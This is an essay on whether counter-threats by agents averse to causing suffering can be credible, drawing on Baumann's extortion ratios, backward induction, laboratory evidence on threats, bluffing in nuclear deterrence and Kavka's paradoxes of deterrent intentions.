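# Credible counter-threats and agents averse to causing suffering

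## What makes a threat or counter-threat credible

A threat is a declared plan to make another party worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it complies with a demand. The target can sometimes answer with a counter-threat, a declared plan to harm the threatener for making the threat or for carrying it out. Nuclear states make counter-threats to one another, and a country that makes extortion a crime makes one on behalf of its citizens. A counter-threat protects the target only if the threatener believes it, which may put agents with strong objections to suffering at a disadvantage. Many of the harms that a person, a state or an AI system could inflict on an adversary consist of suffering or lead to it. Some of these agents refuse to cause any suffering, while others want as little of it as possible, whoever causes it. An adversary who knows this may conclude that they will never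 retaliate.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future by trading with one another. Threats are one of their main reasons for doubt. In a Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that a group could modify or bind itself to produce things that others regard as bad unless those others hand over resources. If groups carry out even a few such threats, much of the value of the future could be lost. The essay adds that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten anyone, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion "even if no threats are ever executed".

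Moorhouse and MacAskill say this in one sentence of a long essay and do not argue for it. They write that they have "not particularly dug into this issue", and that public writing on threats is scarce, partly because people fear that spreading the ideas makes threats more likely. Their sentence combines two claims: that good values make an agent less willing to threaten, and that an agent unwilling to threaten will lose heavily. The first is easy to accept for an agent averse to causing suffering, at least when the threat is to cause suffering, but whether the second is true depends on how threats work.

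### Threats, offers and retaliation

Robert Nozick gave the most influential analysis of coercion in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion* presents it, A coerces B only if A communicates that B's doing something will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, B finds this credible, and B refrains partly for that reason. On this account, a threat that nobody believes is at most an attempt at coercion. A threat is credible when the other side believes it because the speaker would have a reason to carry it out or could not avoid doing so.

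Threats and offers have the same logical form. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. A salesman tells a customer that she gets a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she doesn't. They differ in how refusing compares with the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. The passer-by ends up worse off than her baseline if she refuses, whereas the customer can refuse and be no worse off than if the salesman had never approached her.

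Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with, and the right baseline is not always obvious. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick chose the second baseline because the slave would prefer it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann suggests another baseline, which is what each agent would have done if it were only maximizing its own utility. He admits that this notion is vague. It would also make the slave owner's proposal an offer if he enjoys the beatings.

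The difference between a trade and a threat matters in practice for agents who care about suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who buys a caged bird to set it free, which is a trade made for moral reasons. In another of their examples, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whatever Bob chooses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never appeared. A bird seller who starts trapping more birds because kind people keep buying them is partway between the two cases. Refusing to pay can discourage the extra trapping, because the trapper does it for the money. It would not deter someone who would have hurt the animals anyway, but a credible penalty could deter both.

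Retaliation, like extortion, leaves both parties worse off, but it follows a harmful or uncooperative act by the other side. Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and tolerate proportionate retaliation for practical reasons. The existence of extortion harms most agents, while the prospect of retaliation helps most agents by keeping others cooperative. A counter-threat is retaliation announced in advance. Its purpose is to deter an act by attaching a penalty to it, whereas extortion tries to force the target to do something. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) points out in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that forcing someone to act requires a deadline, since the target can otherwise stall forever, while a deterrent can stay in place indefinitely. He also notes that a threat burdens its maker only when it fails. A counter-threat that works therefore hurts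 nobody, even if the threatened act is dreadful.

### Alice, Bob and two buttons

Baumann gives a small example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

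Three ratios describe the situation. Baumann calls them r₁, r₂ and t:

- r₁ is Alice's gain if Bob pays, divided by her loss if she has to press: 1,000 / 500 = 2.
- r₂ is Bob's cost of giving in, divided by the further loss he suffers if he refuses and she presses: 1,000 / 9,000, or about 0.11.
- t is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice of inflicting it: 10,000 / 500 = 20.

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only when r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. For example, if the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would drop to 0.2 and she would be risking much more than she could gain. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse, because paying would be nearly as bad as the threat. If she asked for only $10, r₂ would be about 0.001 and he would probably pay to end the threat.

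The first two ratios also give break-even probabilities. If Alice is certain to press when Bob refuses, she gains on average from threatening him as long as he gives in more than 1/(1 + r₁) of the time, which here is one time in three. Bob loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 if he refuses and she presses, so on this one occasion he does better to pay if he thinks the chance of her pressing is above just 10%. If she came back for the same sum four more times and he paid each time, he would lose half his money without anyone pressing the button. Moorhouse and MacAskill have this kind of loss in mind. Baumann adds that paying also invites other people to make threats, so giving in may cost Bob well over $1,000.

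Now suppose Bob has a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he declares that he will press it if she presses hers. (Baumann lets Bob's balance go below zero.) If Bob is certain to do this, the situation is the same as if he had no button and Alice's cost her $2,500 and him $11,000.

| | Alice's threat alone | With Bob's counter-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss if she presses | $500 | $2,500 |
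| Bob's loss if she presses | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| r₁, Alice's gain over her loss | 2 | 0.4 |
| r₂, Bob's cost of giving in over his further loss | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| t, harm to Bob over cost to Alice | 20 | 4.4 |
| How often Bob must give in for Alice to break even | 33% | 71% |

Bob's counter-threat protects him by making the worst outcome worse for both of them. The fall in r₁ matters most, because it takes Alice below Baumann's threshold of 1. The harm-to-cost ratio t still comfortably favours her, and r₂ moves slightly in her favour because a refusal that ends with both buttons pressed is worse for Bob than one that ends with only hers pressed.

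It is doubtful that t is needed as a separate test. When Alice's gain is what Bob pays, t equals r₁ × (1 + 1/r₂), so any threat that passes the first two tests also passes the third. Baumann motivates t with a case where Alice's button also destroys all of her own money, which makes t equal to 1. But that change also cuts r₁ to 0.1, which is enough to explain why the threat looks hopeless. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, had already rejected the idea that a threat must hurt its target more than its maker. A driver with a new car can threaten to smash into someone's old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it.

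The right-hand column of the table depends on Alice believing that Bob would act. If she puts the chance at p, pressing her button costs her 500 + 2,000p dollars on average. At p = 1 this is the full $2,500, and at p = 0 the counter-threat has no effect. Her r₁ falls to 1 when p is one quarter, so even a moderate suspicion that Bob might retaliate makes threatening him much less attractive.

But Alice must have that suspicion before she commits herself. Schelling observes that a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed to the act; it can only make the mutual damage certain. If Alice has bound herself to press her button when Bob refuses, and only then learns of his button, his counter-threat adds $2,000 to her losses and $1,000 to his without changing what she does.

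### Reasoning backwards from the last move

Game theorists work out whether Alice should believe him by starting with the last decision. They ask what the player making it would choose, then what the player before would choose knowing that, and so on back to the beginning.

Bob makes the last decision. After Alice has pressed her button and he has lost his $10,000, he can spend another $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of hers. This would not bring his money back, so he won't do it if he cares only about money and will never deal with Alice or any onlooker again. Alice can work this out beforehand, so she ignores the counter-threat.

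But the same reasoning also makes Alice's threat unbelievable. Once Bob has refused, she can either keep $10,000 or pay $500 to ruin him and gain nothing, so she will not press. Bob can foresee this and would refuse, so Alice never makes the threat. In a single encounter between two people who reason this way and cannot commit themselves in advance, Bob therefore needs no counter-threat. But if something makes Alice's threat believable, such as a reputation to keep up, a temper, or a device that commits her, Bob needs something similar to make a counter-threat believable.

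Daniel Ellsberg argued in a 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, that threats are inherently somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. In his account, the threatener must make the threat plausible enough anyway, whether by binding himself or by appearing a little mad. Schelling distinguishes between two kinds of threat. The first only reports what the speaker would want to do in any case, as when a country says it will fight if attacked. The second concerns an act that the speaker has no incentive to perform either before or after the event. Bob's counter-threat is of the second kind. If his button recovered part of the stolen money, it would be of the first kind, and Alice would have good reason to take it seriously.

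A threat that would badly hurt the side making it can survive backward reasoning if giving way would hurt that side more. Slantchev shows this with a stylized version of the Cuban missile crisis in which the United States blockades the island and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. In a war, the Americans would lose 10 and the Soviets 5. But if the Soviets run the blockade and the Americans do nothing, the Americans lose 15, so they would fight. The Soviets would lose only 2 by turning back, so they turn back, even though war would hurt the Americans twice as much. Each side compares only its own outcomes, and Bob's difficulty is that once Alice has pressed, doing nothing is his least bad option.

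People do not always choose the option that pays them most. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran a laboratory game with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. In one version, the first player can share or grab. Sharing gives her $7 and the second player $13. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which gives him $3 and her $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Backward reasoning predicts that she grabs and he accepts. Each session had 20 rounds, with strangers paired each time, and in half the sessions the second player could send a message.

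In the simplest version of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a message that threatened punishment and 46% after other messages. When they grabbed despite a threat, the second player punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% after other messages. Those who already meant to punish may have been the ones who threatened, so this gap doesn't prove that threatening makes people more willing to punish. Across all versions, second players punished about 30% of grabs whether or not the session allowed messages. The researchers therefore also asked people for their plans before play. In the simplest version, second players put their chance of punishing at 38% on average without messages and 45% with them. First players' estimates of that chance rose more, from 41% to 60%, so they seem to have believed threats more than was warranted.

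In the simplest game without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and 8% when it cost them $5. First players seem to have anticipated this. They shared 68% of the time when punishing cost $1 and 8% of the time when it cost $5, although grabbing would have gained them $10 either way.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain punishment by anger. In their model a player's utility is his own payoff minus θ × F × the other player's payoff, where F is his frustration (how far the best he can still expect falls short of what he expected before) and θ measures how much he wants to hurt the other player when frustrated. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting gives him $3 and the first player $17, so it is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him. Punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A player who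 expects his threat to work is frustrated when it fails, which makes him more willing to carry it out. If he had expected her to grab the money, F would be zero and he would take the $3.

In this model, the threat is credible without an enforcement device only because the angry player gains something from the other player's loss. When θ is zero, he always accepts. The stakes were also only a few dollars, and the worst anyone could do to a stranger was leave her with less money.

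Suppose Bob's button takes no money from Alice and works only by making someone suffer, perhaps Alice or people she loves. If he would never press such a button, and Alice knows it, her p is zero and her ratios go back to 2 and 20. If he would press it only to prevent something worse, she will wonder whether pressing it could still prevent anything once his money is gone. A Bob without these scruples would also have no reason to press it after losing his money, but he could rely on his anger, his reputation or a device that leaves him no choice to make the threat credible. How many of these could a Bob who cannot bear to make anyone suffer use?

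## Refusing to cause suffering and wanting less of it

If Bob is averse to causing suffering, he could be a constraint-bound agent, who refuses to cause suffering himself, or a suffering minimizer, who wants less suffering overall. Suppose hurting one person badly were the only way to stop a stranger from hurting five others just as badly. A constraint-bound agent would refuse, while a suffering minimizer would do it.

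Rawling's *Deontology* describes the same difference for killing. Someone can calm an angry mob, and so save many innocent people, by killing one innocent person. Some philosophers hold that an absolute constraint forbids this, even if the killing is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. Others set a threshold, so the killing may be permissible or even required if thousands would otherwise die. Simple consequentialists, who think people should always bring about the best outcome they can, count killings as bad things to minimize and might require this one to save far fewer people. Rawling notes that these views give the same advice in ordinary life and differ only in far-fetched cases. But a person who threatens to make others suffer puts the target in such a case.

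Absolute constraints raise what philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If everyone's rights matter equally, it seems odd to refuse to commit one violation that would prevent several. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases his answer on the relation between the agent and the people the agent would wrong. On this kind of view, the first Bob can agree that his victim's pain matters no more than the pain of the five and still object to inflicting it himself.

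Most people are like neither Bob, because they give suffering some weight but would accept some of it for money, safety or revenge. The more weight they give suffering, the more they behave like the minimizer.

### What each agent may announce, intend and do

Announcing retaliation, intending it and carrying it out are separate steps, because a person can announce retaliation without intending it, or intend it and never have occasion to carry it out. The three kinds of agent differ on all three steps.

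| | Announce retaliation | Sincerely intend it | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-bound agent | Yes, if it may deceive | No | Never |
| Suffering minimizer | Yes, if this lowers expected suffering | It may have reason to, but may be unable to | Only if this prevents more suffering than it causes |
| Agent that gives suffering some weight | Yes | Yes, if it expects to have enough reason to act | Yes, if its other aims outweigh the suffering |

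Announcing a counter-threat is the easiest step to defend. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) distinguishes two principles that opponents of nuclear weapons appeal to. The first is that if an act would be wrong, it is wrong to threaten it. The second is that it is wrong to intend to do it, even conditionally. Only the first rules out a bluff, and McMahan thinks it would be absurd to object to a policy of nuclear deterrence because it involves deceit.

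Pruss (2025) argues in *Nuclear deterrence, part II* that a bluff of this kind is a deception but not a lie. He imagines that a thief in a bathing suit, obviously unarmed, is about to run off with your phone. You point a realistic fake pistol at the thief and shout to drop it. You only want to cause fear, which requires much less than belief, and a thief who keeps running and hears no shot has no reason to feel betrayed. A constraint against causing even mild suffering would rule this out, since fear is unpleasant. But a constraint-bound agent that objects only to serious suffering could make the threat, provided it has no separate objection to deceit.

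Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, explains how someone might be entitled to threaten a harm without being entitled to inflict it. One of her cases is a police officer who warns a fleeing suspect to stop or be shot. Killing someone the law presumes innocent just to prevent his escape is excessive. But the warning is only meant to persuade him to stop, and if it works, nobody gets hurt. The wrongness of fleeing can therefore justify the threat, even though it would not by itself justify the shooting.

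Some philosophers argue that if a threat is legitimate, so is carrying it out. Finkelstein discusses Larry Alexander's argument that if people may threaten a wrongdoer with some harm, they may build a machine that inflicts it automatically, and therefore may also inflict it by hand. Alexander admits that this would allow a town to set up a machine gun to fire on people who trespass on the courthouse lawn, as long as it gave them adequate notice. Finkelstein finds this too permissive. She proposes a limit on which failed threats people may carry out, and this limit matters for the suffering minimizer.

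Sincerely intending to retaliate is harder than announcing that one will. A constraint-bound agent that intended to retaliate would already be prepared to cause suffering it refuses to cause. A minimizer might want the intention because it gives protection, but Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form an intention that it knows would be wrong to act on.

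### Five premises

The case against counter-threats by suffering-averse agents can now take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. A counter-threat deters only if the threatener believes it.
2. Any retaliation that would hurt this threatener must cause suffering.
3. Once the threatener has carried out the threat, retaliation does no good that outweighs that suffering.
4. The agent does not do what it judges to be worse or forbidden.
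5. The threatener knows all this about the agent and its situation.

If all five are true, the threatener will expect no retaliation and the counter-threat will fail.

The first premise holds for all three kinds of agent, although a moderate suspicion of retaliation may be enough to deter. The second premise depends on the threatener and on the means available. It is false for a threatener who cares mostly about money and can lose it without suffering much. Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* asks a related question about nuclear weapons, namely whether any threat strong enough to deter an enemy must be immoral to carry out.

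Premise 3 matters only to agents that weigh outcomes. Premise 4, which forbids retaliation that causes suffering, is enough for a constraint-bound agent to refuse, even if retaliation would clearly do more good than harm.

Whether a suffering minimizer would retaliate depends on whether retaliation could still prevent suffering. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, argues that after a nuclear attack no president could know that there was nothing left to do but take revenge. Some of the enemy's weapons would probably remain unfired, and a counterattack might destroy them or stop the war, though it might also only kill more people. Lewis thinks that it could still be the best gamble available, and that an intention to retaliate only when it would be right is enough to deter an enemy, since even a limited nuclear strike would be dreadful. A suffering minimizer could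 sincerely hold such an intention.

This reply works best when the threatener can do further harm. If Alice threatens to mistreat many animals over several years, hurting her early on may make her stop, in which case premise 3 is false. If her button does all its damage at once and nobody else is watching, premise 3 is probably true.

An agent that gives suffering only some weight will often reject premise 3, because it may care more about revenge or a reputation for toughness than about the suffering. But it doesn't always have such a motive. The Bob who cared only about money had no reason to press his button after losing everything, and caring a little about Alice's suffering would have given him a reason not to.

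### Worth committing to, not worth carrying out

Suppose a threatener might cause 100 units of suffering. The minimizer can bind itself to retaliation that would cause 50 units, and this commitment would cut the chance of the threatened harm from 0.4 to 0.1.

| | Without the commitment | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threatener inflicts the harm | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected suffering from the harm | 40 | 10 |
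| Expected suffering from retaliation | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 15 |

Committing prevents 30 expected units of suffering and adds 5, so the minimizer should commit if it can, assuming that the device would not go off by mistake. But if the threatener inflicts the harm anyway, there are already 100 units of suffering, and retaliation would raise the total to 150. A minimizer that still has a choice will therefore not retaliate. The threatener can predict this, so a promise alone would leave the chance of the harm near 0.4.

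The minimizer has the same aim before and after the threat. Beforehand, its choice affects how likely the harm is. Afterwards, the harm is certain and the minimizer can only choose whether to add to it.

An agent bound by a constraint against causing suffering will not retaliate afterwards. It also will not accept in advance a one-in-ten chance that its own device will make someone suffer, even though accepting would cut total expected suffering by more than half. A looser constraint might permit that risk. Kavka thinks some absolutists could accept a small risk of doing something forbidden to prevent a disaster, but they would have to decide whether one in ten is small enough.

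Finkelstein's limit on carrying out failed threats applies to these numbers. She starts from the philosopher David Gauthier's advice to choose the best plan and then do what it requires, even when a step brings no further benefit. Gauthier had applied this to threats by asking whether the expected benefit of making a threat exceeds the expected loss. Finkelstein objects that someone whose threat has failed can no longer discount the loss, because it has become certain. She therefore compares the expected benefit with the full loss from carrying out the threat.

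Let P₀ be the chance of the harm without the counter-threat, P₁ the chance with it, H the size of the harm and R the suffering that retaliation causes. The two tests are then:

- In advance: (P₀ − P₁) × H > P₁ × R, which gives 30 > 5.
- After failure: (P₀ − P₁) × H > R, which gives 30 > 50.

Only the first inequality holds. If the chances stayed the same, retaliation would satisfy both inequalities if it caused less than 30 units of suffering, and only the first if it caused between 30 and 300. But milder retaliation would probably deter less, so the minimizer could not reduce its counter-threat to 29 units and keep the same protection.

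Under Finkelstein's test, the agent must also treat an improved chance as a benefit in itself. She compares it to a lottery ticket, which may be worth having received even if it doesn't win. On this view, an agent whose counter-threat failed still got what it bargained for, a better chance of avoiding the harm.

A suffering minimizer probably could not accept this, because it cares about how much suffering there is, and an unrealized chance of preventing suffering has prevented none. Even if its retaliation would cause only 20 units of suffering, and so pass Finkelstein's test, the minimizer would see no benefit to offset them. Finkelstein acknowledges that her account will not appeal to people who reject Gauthier's way of reasoning about plans. The rule gives a minimizer that chooses each act by its consequences no reason to retaliate, so it gives a threatener no reason to expect retaliation.

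### Bluffing and concealed values

The fifth premise is often the easiest to attack, because threateners rarely know exactly what their targets value. Someone who threatens to cause suffering usually knows that the target minds suffering, since the threat would be useless otherwise, and so has reason to doubt any counter-threat. But that reason isn't conclusive, because a father who would pay any ransom to spare his child pain might also be glad to hurt the kidnapper.

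In the two-button case, a one-in-four chance that Bob would retaliate was enough to make threatening him unattractive. Even if Alice is sure that a constraint-bound or minimizing Bob would never retaliate, a one-in-four chance that he is neither, and would retaliate out of anger, could still deter her. This protects a scrupulous Bob because less scrupulous people exist and Alice can't tell him apart from them. She may also be unsure how strong his scruple is. If it has a threshold, she has to guess where it lies, and a larger threat is more likely to cross it.

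Bluffing appeals to a suffering minimizer. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) points out that a country that secretly decides never to use its weapons runs no risk of doing the forbidden thing, though it may be exposed. Suppose again that the harm is 100, and for simplicity that its probability falls linearly from 0.4, when the threatener is sure that nobody will retaliate, to 0.1, when he is sure that somebody will. If he thinks a bluff has an even chance of being genuine, it cuts expected suffering from 40 to 25. The binding commitment cuts it to 15, because it is fully believed. The bluff does better than the commitment only if the threatener thinks it more than five-sixths likely to be genuine. A constraint-bound agent doesn't face this choice, because it refuses the commitment anyway.

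Finkelstein gives two reasons for doubting that bluffs can work. First, people eventually see through a practice of bluffing, because nothing happens when they ignore the warnings. Second, if two rational people each know that the other is rational, and bluffing is the rational thing to do, the one who hears a threat will conclude that it is a bluff. The second argument is convincing when the hearer also knows what the speaker wants. When he doesn't, the threat may come from someone who would enjoy carrying it out, so he can't dismiss it just by assuming that the speaker is rational.

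He can still ask how strongly a threat indicates what someone will do. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann observes that everyone has an interest in appearing firm, whatever they plan to do, so a rational listener should change his mind only as much as the strength of the signal warrants. Words alone are a weak signal, though people in the laboratory game that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran believed them more than they should have.

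Kavka expects bluffing to be promising in most cases, with three exceptions: the defender lies badly, the defender is a group with a collective decision procedure, or the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well. The first and third could be a problem for a person whose friends all know how gentle he is. The second is a problem for states and other organizations, which have to tell many of their own members what they plan to do.

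A nuclear deterrent needs a long chain of command, and McMahan thinks that if everyone in it were bluffing, an adversary would soon find out. The officers lower down must therefore be people who would obey an order to fire. McMahan adds that politicians in a democracy could not run for office on a promise to bluff. The philosopher Michael Clark likewise thinks bluffing would probably fail in a democracy.

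Britain's arrangements leave more room for a bluff than this suggests. Each prime minister writes secret letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The New Statesman, drawing on a BBC radio documentary, lists four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine at the service of an ally, or let the captain decide. A prime minister who would never retaliate can therefore be the only person who has to keep that secret, while the crew remains sincerely ready to fire. But a strictly constraint-bound prime minister might find it hard to accept being in charge of people who are prepared to kill on command.

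A prime minister who would never use nuclear weapons can't bluff about it after saying so publicly. Jeremy Corbyn said when he was leader of the Labour Party that he would never press the nuclear button. BBC News reported in *Corbyn accuses defence chief of political bias in nuclear row* that Sir Nicholas Houghton, the head of the armed forces, said it would worry him if that view came to power, because deterrence "rests on the credibility of its use". Corbyn could hardly have concealed his view without giving up his campaign against nuclear weapons, which was partly why his supporters had elected him. Other agents who want to persuade people to care about suffering face the same choice between arguing for their values in public and keeping adversaries in doubt about them.

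A leader with scruples can compromise by not saying whether they would retaliate. The Herald reported that Emily Thornberry, a member of Corbyn's team, told interviewers it was best not to say whether one would use the weapons. Asked what Corbyn would do if an enemy had struck the north of England and was about to strike London, she replied: "Who knows? That's kind of the point." She pointed out that recent Conservative leaders had said they would press the button. Those statements make silence less useful to such a leader, because if everyone who is willing to retaliate says so, an adversary can reasonably take silence as a sign of unwillingness.

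An organization with public rules has even less room for ambiguity. If its charter forbids it to cause suffering, and its members or the courts would enforce the charter, a threatener can read the charter and learn that the organization wouldn't carry out a counter-threat to cause suffering. A rule against causing suffering "except in extreme circumstances" would leave some doubt, but it would also permit what a constraint-bound organization wants to forbid.

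In the most extreme case Baumann imagines, agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. He also mentions advanced AI systems that might predict people's behaviour perfectly while remaining opaque to them. Nobody could bluff such an adversary. Some writers think being predictable is an advantage here, because the predictable side can commit itself first and be sure that the other side will notice. But the adversary would also foresee whether a suffering minimizer would abandon its commitment, so announcing one would help only if the minimizer were actually disposed to retaliate.

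## Whether a moral agent can intend to retaliate

A genuine disposition to retaliate could protect a suffering minimizer even from an adversary who predicts it perfectly, but the minimizer may be unable to acquire one. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks what a good agent should do when only a sincere intention to commit a terrible act will prevent a terrible outcome. His example is a superpower, N, whose rival might destroy it or use nuclear blackmail to dominate the world. N is confident that a sincere threat of retaliation would deter the rival, and fears that word of a bluff would leak. But N knows that striking back after an attack would kill many millions of civilians and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

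Kavka calls N's predicament a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
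4. If the offence occurred, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In his 1987 book, Kavka replaced the comparison of harms in condition 3 with a requirement that, given the harms and probabilities, a rational utilitarian calculation would substantially favour having the intention. This is better because the size of the harms alone doesn't determine whether the risk is worth taking. A minimizer that could cut expected suffering from 40 units to 15 by committing itself to retaliate would meet the new condition, if the units are large enough.

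Kavka thinks such situations are rare because a bluff will usually be promising. They may be less rare for agents averse to causing suffering. Condition 1 mentions innocent people, and almost everyone thinks it is wrong to punish them, but a suffering minimizer also counts the attacker's pain as a reason not to retaliate. It can therefore face the same problem even when no bystander is at risk. If its values are public, its bluffs will also often fail.

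### Three paradoxes

Kavka's argument needs one moral assumption, that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when an enormous amount of harm is at stake. He restricts this to cases where people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice and the best act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

It follows that an agent can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. Condition 4 makes retaliation wrong. The other conditions make the intention by far the best protection against a disaster, and the agent will probably never have to act on it, so the assumption implies that forming the intention is right.

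This contradicts what Kavka calls the wrongful intentions principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up, because a man who plans a murder and fails only because his victim has a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. The same seems true of conditional intentions. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly better just because the neighbour stays polite.

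Kavka replies that N wants a deterrent intention only for its effect on the rival, and may hate the thought of acting on it. Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, so judging them by those acts is reasonable. A deterrent intention also changes what someone else does, and Kavka thinks a moral assessment must count that effect.

A rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, even if forming it is right. Such an agent knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that does not accept these as conclusive reasons for itself isn't morally good, and one that accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway isn't rational. The agent can vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. Even if the vow produced a disposition to retaliate, this would not be a rational intention, because it would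 go against the agent's own view of its reasons.

A vengeful person, who would punish the offence however much that harmed others, can easily form the intention to retaliate. A morally good person can't, even when forming it would be right, and the reason isn't ignorance or weakness. This conflicts with the right-good principle, which says that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Kavka explains the conflict by noting that an intention is both the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out, so people can judge it as part of either. The two judgements usually agree, but in a special deterrent situation they don't.

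A good agent could still try to become a worse one. It would have to start giving some reasons the wrong weight, for example by caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. It couldn't do this just by deciding to, so it would need something outside it to change its values, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka compares this to a lazy student enrolling at a fine college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits. The agent could also hand the decision to a machine or a vengeful person, and Kavka treats its altered future self as another such delegate. He concludes that if enough is at stake, a rational and good agent would be morally right to try to corrupt itself. This conclusion contradicts the virtue preservation principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous.

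The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a justified sacrifice of moral integrity makes no sense, since someone who is justified in making it keeps their integrity. Kavka answers that people can lose virtue without doing wrong, by justifiably starting a process that later makes them worse. Another objection is that bluffing would be more likely to work than self-corruption. Kavka replies that an agent can do both, bluffing while it tries to acquire the intention and continuing to bluff if it fails. But if its opponent sees through bluffs, the attempt at self-corruption has to succeed.

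Corruption could also cause harm unrelated to the threat. The minimizer's commitment to retaliate reduces expected suffering by 25 units. If the minimizer can form the intention only by caring less about suffering in general, and then causes more than 25 units elsewhere, it would have done better not to corrupt itself. A constraint-bound agent has a further objection. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing, as when someone speeds to hospital with a patient, from risking deliberate killing, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. Self-corruption is like joining the gang, because the agent risks later causing suffering on purpose.

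Kavka also considers an agent that is already somewhat corrupt and intends to retaliate. Reforming could be wrong for this agent, because it would lose the intention and the protection the intention provides. A person or state under threat could therefore have a moral reason to put off becoming averse to causing suffering.

According to Kavka, people with extreme moral views can avoid the paradoxes. An act-utilitarian, who always judges acts by their consequences, can accept all three conclusions and drop the principles they contradict. An "Extreme Kantian", who thinks only character and will matter morally, can reject all three. A suffering minimizer is like the act-utilitarian and can easily accept that it ought to acquire the intention to retaliate, but accepting this doesn't help it do so. An agent strictly bound by constraints is like the Kantian and has no reason to try, so it is just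 as exposed to threats.

### Judging the intention and the act

Dworkin classifies philosophers by whether they think it permissible to use nuclear weapons and to threaten to use them. This gives four positions on deterrent intentions. He knows of nobody who thinks that using the weapons is permissible but threatening to use them is not.

| | Carrying it out is right | Carrying it out is wrong |
|---|---|---|
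| **Forming the intention is right** | Gauthier in 1984 | Kavka, Lewis |
| **Forming the intention is wrong** | Nobody | Kenny, Dworkin |

Anthony Kenny argued in 1965 that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. Kavka replies that because this argument relies on the wrongful intentions principle, Kenny has given at best one side of a paradox. According to Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), Kenny later took the stricter view that being willing to retaliate is already gravely immoral, even for someone who hasn't finally decided to. A constraint-bound agent that agreed with him could not even leave open whether it would retaliate.

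Dworkin also condemns both the intention and the act, but he reasons in the opposite direction. He thinks bombing noncombatants is wrong because threatening them is wrong. He asks whether a threat can be justified to the people it puts at risk. It can be justified to an attacker, because people may use force to defend themselves and may therefore threaten to use it, but not to civilians who have attacked nobody. When a threat is justified in this way, Dworkin thinks carrying it out needs no further moral justification.

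Dworkin tests what agents intend by comparing two imaginary shields, each of which turns back half the missiles fired at a country. One sends them to the attacker's cities, and the other sends them back to their launch sites, many of which are near cities. Both shields might kill the same number of people, but he permits only the second. A defender who uses the first needs civilians to be in danger and would have to re-aim if the attacker moved the civilians, while a defender who uses the second could be glad if the attacker moved its missiles away from the cities. This distinction would matter to an agent that refuses to use suffering as a means, but not to a minimizer or to an agent whose constraint covers all the suffering it can foresee.

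MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs David Gauthier's 1984 argument that retaliation is rational roughly as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the agent's aims best, so it is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliation must be rational too. The obvious difficulty is that one can also reason from the act to the intention. Retaliation only adds to the harm, so it is irrational, and therefore intending it is irrational as well.

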